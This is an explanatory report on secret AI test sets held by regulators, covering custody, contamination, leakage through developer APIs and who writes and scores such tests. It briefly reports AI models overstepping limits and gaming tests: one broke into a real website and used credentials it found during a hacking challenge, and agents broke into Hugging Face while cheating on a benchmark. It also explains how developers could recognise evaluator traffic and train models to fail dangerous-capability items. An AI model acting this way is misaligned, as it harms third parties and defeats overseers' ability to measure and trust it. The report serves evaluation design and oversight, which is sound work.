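# Secret AI test sets held by regulators: custody, leakage, rotation and the right to contest results

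## What a regulator-held test set is and why its content is kept secret

A regulator-held test set is a collection of questions and tasks that a public authority, or a body working for it, uses to examine AI models and keeps secret from the companies that build them. The authority may want to know whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or handle a dangerous pathogen, or whether it refuses to. Researchers call the public version a benchmark. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community adopts to compare methods. A secret test set also consists of data and a metric, but far fewer people can see it. Its content is kept secret because, as in a school exam, a candidate who has read the questions beforehand gets a mark that is a poor guide to what the candidate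 can do.

### The parts of a test

An *item* is one test question or task, together with its answer key or scoring rule. Items differ greatly in size. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the kinds of item it uses. These include short open-ended questions and "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a string of text (the flag) hidden in a target computer system.

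The *scorer* is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. A few lines of code can check a hidden flag, because the correct string is always the same. Open-ended answers need judgement, so the AI Security Institute gives a second language model a rubric, written by experts in the field, that sets out what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. This kind of scorer makes errors. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes an early round of testing in which the grading model accepted fewer than 1% of the answers that human graders had marked wrong. It was worse at recognising partly correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.52 between the model and the humans, compared with 0.8 among the humans.

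A score also needs a reference point, such as a human baseline or a pass threshold. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts averaged 48% on the institute's private chemistry questions and 38% on its private biology questions. A pass threshold is a level that triggers some consequence when a model reaches it or falls short of it. Larger tasks also need a test environment. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines across which a model must carry out a 32-step attack. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

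An authority can hide each of these parts separately. The institute gives away Inspect, the software it runs its tests on, but keeps its chemistry and biology questions private. The answer key can be stored on a different machine from the questions. An authority can publish the threshold, so that a developer knows what result its model has to reach, without revealing the tasks. It could also publish sample tasks and keep the threshold secret. "Secret test" can therefore mean different things, and whether a developer can contest a result depends a good deal on which parts it has seen.

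### What goes wrong when the items are known

*Contamination* occurs when test content or close copies of it enter a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train language models on large parts of the internet, where published tests end up. A developer can also add test content to the training data on purpose.

A small example shows the effect. Take a test of 100 items and a model that would solve 50% of fresh ones. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to 30. It gets those 30 right and solves half of the remaining 70, which makes 35, so its score is 65%. In general, if *m* is the memorised share and *p* the model's success rate on fresh items, the score is

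*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*.

With a pass threshold of 60%, the model passes a test it should fail. An evaluator who knew *m* could recover the true score of 50% by calculating (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.70. But evaluators rarely know *m*, because developers seldom let outsiders inspect their training data, and they can't tell from a score of 65% alone whether the model had memorized some of the answers.

Evaluators can get around this by writing new items and comparing scores on them with scores on the public ones. In the same early round, the AI Security Institute ran 95 public hacking challenges, 83 for high-school students and 12 for university students, and added 10 private ones that could not have been in any training set. Models did about equally well on the private challenges, and the institute concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain its results. That conclusion is reasonable,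 but the check could only have caught a large effect, because with ten private challenges each one counts for ten percentage points.

Memorised answers raise a score, but on many of the tests regulators care about, the developer would prefer a low score, because a high one means the model can do something dangerous. The AI Security Institute notes a concern that someone might manipulate a future system to fail specific evaluation tasks. A developer that knew the 30 items in the example could train its model to get them wrong, and the score would fall to 35%. The same leak can therefore make a model look 15 points more or less capable than it is.

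Developers can also teach to the test without leaked items if they know the test method. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a system that sorts cases into positive and negative. If its developer knows that the evaluator will measure only the share of actual positives the system catches, the developer can raise that share by making the system call more cases positive, which also produces more false alarms. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their other example is Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. Bucknall and colleagues suppose that Volkswagen could not have written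 this software without detailed knowledge of the procedure. They add that an AI developer would not even need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Some items are kept secret for a different reason, because they are dangerous to read. A good question about making a pathogen more transmissible, together with its correct answer, contains some of the knowledge the test is meant to guard. Such items remain hazardous after they are no longer used for testing, so they need to stay secret longer than ordinary items, which can be published once they are retired.

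### Degrees of secrecy

A *public set* is a test set open to everyone, including developers. A *held-out set* is kept from the developers of the models it tests. The *custodian* is the body that stores the set and controls who may see or run it. An *exposure* is any event that makes an item readable by a person or system outside the custodian.

Running a test often exposes its questions to the developer. A held-out set that has been sent to developers' servers during testing is called a *semi-private set*. It is unpublished, but its secrecy depends partly on the developers' promises. The term comes from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Bucknall and colleagues recount that its makers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the semi-private puzzles and held back the fully private ones because the test had to run through OpenAI's own interface. A *reserve set* consists of items that no model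 has yet processed. A custodian who suspects a leak can use it to test models on questions they have had no chance to learn.

Items move through these states in one direction. A reserve item becomes a used one the first time a model answers it, and it cannot return to reserve because the custodian cannot take back what the developer's server has received.

Evaluators can also spoil test items themselves. They put much effort into elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. If they tune those prompts on the same items they later score, the result will be too high. The AI Security Institute therefore tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another.

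### The parties and what each wants

Any such test involves six roles, although one body may fill several of them. The AI Security Institute designs and runs its own evaluations. The European Commission's AI Office buys some of its material from outside. For example, SecureBio (2026) announced that the office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats.

| Party | Role | Wants hidden | Wants shown |
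|---|---|---|---|
| Item writer | Drafts tasks and answer keys | Hazardous knowledge in the items | That competent people checked them |
| Custodian | Stores the set and controls access | Items, keys and the reserve | Who has seen or run what |
| Evaluator | Runs the test on the model | Items and methods | The exact model version, and a version without safeguards |
| Developer | Builds the model and usually hosts it | Weights, architecture, training data | What the evaluator does on its servers, and the grounds for a bad result |
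| Deciding authority | Attaches consequences to the result | Whatever would spoil the next test | Enough evidence to defend its decision |
| Public | Lives with the model and the decision | Dangerous content | Whether the test is sound and applied to all alike |

The sharpest conflict is between evaluator and developer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a privacy problem arises when the evaluator requires information that the developer wants to keep private. If the developer also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private, the problem is mutual, and neither side can have everything it requires unless the other gives up some privacy.

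An evaluator needs to know what the model trained on to interpret a score, but training data are among the things developers guard most closely, for commercial and legal reasons. The developer wants assurance that outsiders using its system keep to the agreed limits and protect what they have access to. The obvious way to get that assurance is to monitor their traffic, but that traffic includes the test items, which the developer has no real need to read.

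Developers also have a better argument for seeing the method, which is that their input can improve the test. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues grant that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that deeper access to the model would give evaluators much of the same benefit. Evaluators would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may well justify the extra work. The AI Security Institute takes a middle position. It wants regular technical discussions with a company's staff before and during testing, and wants to share enough for the company to trust the results and act on them, without revealing its full methodology.

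Wohnig and colleagues object that a private benchmark moves authority to its curator, who alone controls the tasks, the scoring and who gets tested. In their example, two models each solve half of all tasks of some kind, but not the same half. A curator who picks only tasks that the first solves and the second fails will report a large difference between equally capable models, and nobody who can't see the selection can tell. The objection becomes political when a government holds the test. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, on the American plan for a secret cyber test: "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". An authority can partly answer the objection by publishing the test's design while withholding its content, but outsiders still can't find errors in the answer key.

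### Why a model is harder to examine in secret than a person

Exam boards have long kept test papers secret from very large numbers of candidates. Wohnig and colleagues argue that AI testing should meet the standard set by the SAT and the GRE, two American admissions tests. The comparison is fair for proctors, identity checks and appeals, which AI testing mostly lacks, but it is weaker for secrecy.

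Testing a closed model, one whose developer does not release its parameters, normally means sending the questions to the company that trained it. The model runs on machines that the developer controls, so the evaluator has to submit each question in full, and those machines can store it exactly. By contrast, a person who sits the GRE sees the questions under supervision and leaves with only what they remember, perhaps a few questions in rough wording.

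Each run sends the test content to the developer's server again. On "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In a task of this kind, the model issues a command, receives the output and decides what to do next, so the server also receives the test environment, piece by piece.

Test questions can leak through the log on the server. Answering a question does not alter the model's parameters, and by default the model carries nothing over to the next run. Exposure becomes contamination when someone, accidentally or deliberately, uses that log to train a later model. The safeguard against this is usually a promise. Some developers offer certain customers *zero data retention*, a contractual commitment not to store their prompts and outputs, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether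 evaluators get such terms or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them.

A leak also affects more in AI testing than in a school exam, because a developer that trains on leaked questions passes the gain to every copy of its model, while a student who studies them improves only one mark. The developer then returns to the same examiner with its next release. The AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, many of them from a small number of companies.

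The evaluator does have one advantage over the examination board, in that it does not have to send out the answer key. A log of the test contains the question and the model's reply, but no mark. The evaluator loses this advantage if the scorer is a commercial model on a company's server, because the rubric is then sent there along with the reply.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly avoid this difficulty because the evaluator can run them on its own hardware without sending anything back to the company that made them. But in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests of mid-2026, the strongest open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. So the models a regulator most needs to test are mostly ones it cannot run on its own machines.

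Governments have nevertheless begun to hold tests of this kind. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), orders a classified cyber benchmark, and *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes NIST's sequestered tests. The European Union has legal powers for confidential testing under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and a consortium contracted to supply the material. The UK AI Security Institute's private test sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, are already in regular use.

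## Who writes the tasks and who holds them

A secret test involves four jobs: writing the items, storing them, running and scoring the test, and deciding what follows from the score. When a government tests an AI model, giving several of these jobs to the same body causes problems. Writers who score their own test are poorly placed to notice mistakes in the answer key. A custodian that depends on a developer's money may find it hard to refuse that developer access to the items. An authority that both scores the test and decides what follows can change the threshold after seeing the results.

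Separating the jobs also has a drawback, because some knowledge of how a test was developed is lost whenever it changes hands. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators may need to know this in detail to interpret the results. Developing a method for drawing out a particular model's abilities can also require as much access to the model as using the method does.

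### The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

The United States has placed most of the work on its cyber test inside security agencies. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA is the country's signals intelligence service, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role.

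The same bodies had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. Under the order, "[s]uch a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" after consultation with other officials. On a narrow reading, this sentence has the director set the threshold but does not specify who decides whether each model meets it. Most commentators think the director does both.

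A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and helps choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as a licensing scheme. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that disputes its designation has no remedy under the order itself. The developer might not see the evidence either, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

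The order does not settle who writes the tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark, but finds the roles and resources for building it unclear. The money has to come from existing budgets. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished the framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participants.

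The Congressional Research Service says the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also warns that federal systems holding model details and threat data in one place would attract attackers. The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks, because the government can pressure developers in other ways. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) notes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while officials were still drafting the framework.

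### Outside data at NIST

NIST divides the jobs differently in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations write the tests, each submitting an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. NIST stores the data in a closed environment, runs the models and computes the scores. It then publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty, but no official decision depends on the results.

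The tests so far have little to do with dangerous capabilities. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three. One involves controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons) and has 641 trials. Another involves checking variants in human genomes and has 10,000 trials, and the third involves recognizing public safety events in images and has 3,000. The table of models has one entry, "Example Model 1".

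NIST supplies the infrastructure, and the data provider gets measurements of leading models on its own problem without running an evaluation. At first, NIST will choose providers partly by how easily it can integrate their tests, so the early topics will reflect convenience as well as need. Models are evaluated on a first-come, first-served basis.

On its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is not secret but that federal agencies must safeguard. However, the road map lists security strong enough for operational data of this kind as an aim for the finished programme, so a provider with sensitive data would do well to ask what protection exists today.

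The weak point is the provider's own copy. NIST can secure the data it receives, but it has to rely on the provider's assurance that nobody else has it. A provider that also trains models, or sells data to companies that do, would have an advantage on its own test.

### Government institutes and their contractors

The UK AI Security Institute does the first three jobs itself, with public money. It depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It cannot block a release, so the developer normally decides what to do about a bad result. Keeping the work in one place limits how many people see the test items, but it also gives outsiders little chance of finding mistakes in them.

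Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading company. OpenAI writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work with the British and American institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. That is a good outcome, but the collaboration makes each institute a partner of the company it examines.

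CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also works with a contractor, Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which the two developed together. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale has tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

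Scale AI has specialists that a small institute would struggle to hire, but it also has a conflict of interest. It sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A government that relies on such a contractor needs to know who at the company can open the test file.

### Consortia, nonprofits and commercial evaluators

MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and universities, released AILuminate in December 2024 to test whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. The group that designed it included academics and staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The first full version had 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons published half of them for practice and kept the other half for scoring. Several language models evaluate the answers, and MLCommons publishes a grade from "poor" to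 "excellent".

Companies that face the test therefore help pay for it and decide what counts as a pass. Rivalry between members gives some protection against leaks, because no member wants a competitor to see the hidden prompts. It gives less protection against interests they share, such as having an easy standard.

The nonprofit evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That makes it hard for one developer to cut off its funding, but a developer can still refuse it access. METR has also disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed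 its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A nonprofit that stored a national test set would need to withstand much more determined attacks.

Commercial evaluators can make mistakes in running a test even if they keep its items secret. Irregular, one such evaluator, ran hacking challenges for OpenAI in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI reports that a configuration error gave the environment internet access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and operated the site with credentials it found.

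### The FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over ownership of a secret test involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred new math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The research institute Epoch AI released it in November 2024 but kept almost all of the problems private. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

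In January 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong complained about this on the contributors' behalf. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them.

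Epoch then set out the terms in more detail. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was completing. Epoch could publish its own evaluations of any model.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December figure does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two organisations had used different versions of the problem set. But no outsider could check the December figure at the time, because OpenAI had paid for the test, held most of the answers and run the model itself.

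The holdout only partly fixed the problem. A developer can't copy withheld solutions into its training data, but if it employs mathematicians it can work out some of the answers, and it can tell from the questions alone which skills to train. Epoch would have been in a stronger position if its first contract had specified who owned the items, who could see them and when contributors would learn who the sponsor was.

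### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators study how a company trains and uses a model, as well as what the finished model can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent harm from its internal use, and cannot show whether the company's own monitoring works. Its example is an incident from that summer, recounted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

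The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

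Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Newer partners get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

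These partners vary in their independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

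METR's work at Anthropic from August to October shows how a right of redaction can limit what evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others speed up. He also described this work as separate from the new embedding programme. METR could only publish its disagreement, and Anthropic decided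 how to respond.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the company's controls. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training process that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

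Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's conditions. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices. Transluce may ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will report what it requested and received. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce states that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged in September.

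Embedded evaluators cannot replace a secret test set. In Transluce's pilot, most of the material under review consists of OpenAI's own alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents. Transluce may also use some of its own evaluations, but it must run them on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so it has to assume that the company could read them. Embedding suits questions about training and monitoring, but a regulator that wants to use test items the developer has not seen still needs a custodian outside the company.

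| Arrangement | Writes items | Stores them | Runs and scores | Decides what follows | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 benchmark | Federal agencies; exact roles unclear | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | NSA director | Existing agency budgets |
| NIST AITE | Outside data providers | NIST; providers keep originals | NIST | No official decision | NIST; providers bring data |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | The institute | Usually the developer | UK government |
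| AILuminate | MLCommons and contractors | MLCommons | MLCommons | No official decision | Largely members |
| FrontierMath in 2024 | Mathematicians for Epoch AI | Epoch AI and OpenAI | OpenAI for the December score | No official decision | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with review by Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing |

### Should the NSA mark its own test?

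In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard under Order 14409 and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside validation by experts who could catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services.

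The proposal deals well with dependence on developers. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on fees from the companies they would assess. Liu thinks the extra cost is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Finding the time may be harder, since the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it.

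The centres are less clearly independent of the NSA. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies in their favour, but a laboratory that relies on the Defense Department for contracts has reason to soften its criticism of the department. The NSA sponsors one candidate, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre could still usefully find a broken task or a wrong answer key, but it is less likely to tell its sponsor that the whole threshold is in the wrong place.

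The main argument for leaving cyber tests with the security agencies is that agencies that break into foreign networks know of weaknesses with no public record. A test built on those weaknesses would be realistic, but its tasks, like questions about pathogens, would contain dangerous information. The column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the review mostly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

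The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Designating a model gives the government early access to it, and the NSA has said that it wants access to all AI models, so it could gain from a low threshold. The risk is that the agency serves its own operational needs rather than those of the industry it oversees, as in the usual form of regulatory capture. Funding from neutral sources would not remove that risk. A second body could at least rerun the scoring and check that the agency applied the same threshold to each company.

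Civilian evaluators gain nothing from calling a model dangerous, but they may need the developer's goodwill, and sometimes its fees, to keep working. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes negotiate access for evaluators, so that access depends less on contracts with the companies being tested. The institutes could also accredit evaluators and temporarily take on their legal liability.

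### Sorting a biology test and a cyber test

In the same report, Thurnherr and colleagues offer a way to decide case by case who should write a test. A public institute can write it alone, write it jointly with contracted experts, pay a third party to write it independently, or leave it to the AI company. They say there are nine criteria for the choice but describe only eight. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise a writer needs, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test and the writer's incentive to prevent harm. The other four concern the method: the depth of access to the model, the cost, the technical skill required and how easily others can verify the finished test. The authority first identifies who could do the work, then looks among them for speed and independence. If a candidate's interests diverge from the public's, it also asks whether officials would notice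 a bad test.

To test whether a chatbot helps people towards a biological weapon with information that is already public, the authors propose a human uplift study, in which researchers measure how much the model helps people at a related task. Writing the test takes rare expertise in biosecurity but no classified data, and it requires deep access to the model only if the developer plans to release the weights. The authors expect the cost to be low, which seems optimistic if volunteers have to work in a laboratory. A developer working alone has poor incentives, because a failure to detect the danger could harm a great many people outside the company. The authors conclude that public bodies should fund several third parties, and perhaps also oblige companies to develop tests that others can verify.

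Another biology test probes the inside of a model for detailed instructions on advanced weapons. The evaluator needs extensive access and possibly classified information, so the paper assigns this work to public institutes instead.

For cyber misuse, they consider a black-box test, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Expertise exists inside and outside government, most of the information is unclassified, and the evaluator needs no special access. As with biology, the harm could be large and would fall on others. There is also little agreement yet on method. They would again fund outsiders to write the tasks, which is nearly the opposite of Order 14409.

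The two positions are compatible if sensitivity is given more weight as a criterion. Writers need security clearance for tasks that use unpublished vulnerabilities, but not for a simulated company network with known kinds of flaws. Few private organisations can work with unpublished vulnerabilities on a large scale, so an authority could commission the ordinary tasks from several outside teams and have a security agency write a smaller classified part. The criteria don't address storage, however. Every outside team knows the tasks it wrote, so the authority would have to combine their work itself and keep the final selection secret from all of them.

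## How running a test through a developer's interface exposes it

However well a custodian guards its test files, it has to send the questions to the developer when it tests a closed model. Evaluators reach such a model through an API (application programming interface), which carries text from a customer's software to the developer's servers and returns the model's reply. Developers publish terms that limit how long they store this text and how they use it, and since 2023 those terms have largely ruled out training on customers' prompts. But in June 2026 Anthropic made storage mandatory for text that customers send to its most capable models, which are the ones a regulator most wants to test.

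### The path of one prompt

When an evaluator sends a model a question about a dangerous virus, the evaluator's software encrypts the request so that no one on the network can read it in transit. The request is decrypted before it reaches the model, sometimes on another company's equipment. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses, so Cloudflare's machines may handle the readable question before OpenAI's do.

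Some evaluators also use a middleman that forwards requests to whichever company hosts a model, so they need to know which company that is. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents on private tasks, used an automatic check before each run to confirm which model was answering. At one point the check examined the default route of the middleman, OpenRouter, while the study ran on a different host. The researchers corrected this, but an evaluator that made the same mistake would be wrong about who had received its test items.

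The model needs the question in readable form on the server, so the machine's owner can read it too, unless the model runs in a secure enclave, a protected environment described in the next section. The server also keeps a cache of intermediate results, which saves work when another request begins with the same text. The cache holds numbers computed from the prompt rather than the prompt itself, but someone with the model could in principle reconstruct much of the wording from them. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data on its machines for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a cache held only in memory. Google's cloud service moves data that no longer fits in memory to encrypted long-term storage for up to 24 hours. This is on by default for the models that support it, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how to switch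 it off.

Developers keep each customer's cache separate, but middlemen can undo this by sending many customers' requests through a single account. *KeyPooling* (2026) examined six software packages for running these services. Operators could set up five of them to give each customer a separate account with the developer, but none of the six documented a rule that enforced this. A customer on a shared account could send a guessed question and infer from an unusually quick or cheap reply that someone else had just sent the same text. The risk to a secret test is small because this only confirms a guess, and an evaluator can avoid it by using its own account with the developer.

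The request log is a bigger risk because it contains the full text. Developers keep these logs mainly to detect misuse. Programs called classifiers scan the prompts and replies for signs of, say, weapons development, and may add their results to the log. Staff can then read some of the flagged text. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can do this, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Some customers can also get records of who has looked at their data. These records are better evidence than a promise, but they cover people reading the text and might not reveal a program copying it.

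The evaluator can create further copies without meaning to. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a five-year retention period for data attached to feedback, such as a bug report. If an evaluator includes a transcript when reporting a fault, that copy will probably outlast the test set. Batch processing, which handles many requests together, also stores text, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's zero-retention terms cover it. OpenAI's terms also exclude its service for running evaluations, which stores data until the customer deletes it.

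Anthropic does not block such features for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The agreement does not cover data sent through these features, so one careless setting in the test software can put test questions outside it. The agreement also does not cover questions that a researcher tries out in Anthropic's web console. Anthropic stores definitions of the required reply format for up to 24 hours after their last use, so an evaluator should not include the answer options of a multiple-choice question in them.

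### What questions are worth without answers

The answer key normally stays with the evaluator, but the developer can often produce its own. It can pay experts to answer the questions, as it could with the FrontierMath holdout, or give the questions to a stronger, unreleased model. Evaluators also usually ask each question several times, so the developer can use the most common reply as a good guess at the answer if the right replies agree and the wrong ones differ.

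Reinforcement learning requires only a task and a way to recognise success, so a developer could train on some test tasks without a written answer. For example, if it could rebuild the target system of a hacking challenge from the commands and outputs in its log, it could plant a new flag and train a model on the challenge.

A developer could also use the questions without copying any of them. From five hundred questions on virology, it would learn which techniques the evaluator considers important, and could commission training material on those. The model would improve more on the test than on the subject as a whole, and a search of the training data for test items would find nothing.

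Lowering a score is even easier than raising one, because the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. If it wants its model to look less dangerous, it can train the model to refuse the questions or answer vaguely. Tests of dangerous capabilities are therefore little protected by the fact that the log doesn't contain the answer key.

### How a developer can recognise an evaluator

To exploit the test questions, a developer first has to find them among its other customers' requests, which is usually easy. Every request carries a key that identifies the paying account, and a customer who wants zero data retention has to identify itself to the developer when applying for it. So few accounts have access to an unreleased model that the developer knows who is testing it and when.

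The traffic also has a recognisable pattern. An evaluator sends the same few hundred questions in the same format, repeats each one a fixed number of times, and often does so shortly before a release. If it uses a public tool such as the AI Security Institute's Inspect, the standard wording around the questions may identify them as a test. Some customers also label their requests. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* records that in November 2026 Google released a label, intended for monitoring abuse, that identifies the end user behind each request. An evaluator that labelled its teams this way would let the developer group its test requests by team.

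For released models, an evaluator can be less conspicuous by opening an account in another name and mixing the test questions with ordinary requests. This protects against special treatment by the developer, such as when Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests, but the evaluator gives up the stricter storage terms it could negotiate under its own name. It also doesn't work before release, when a bad result would be most useful.

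### Early test data and OpenAI's old terms

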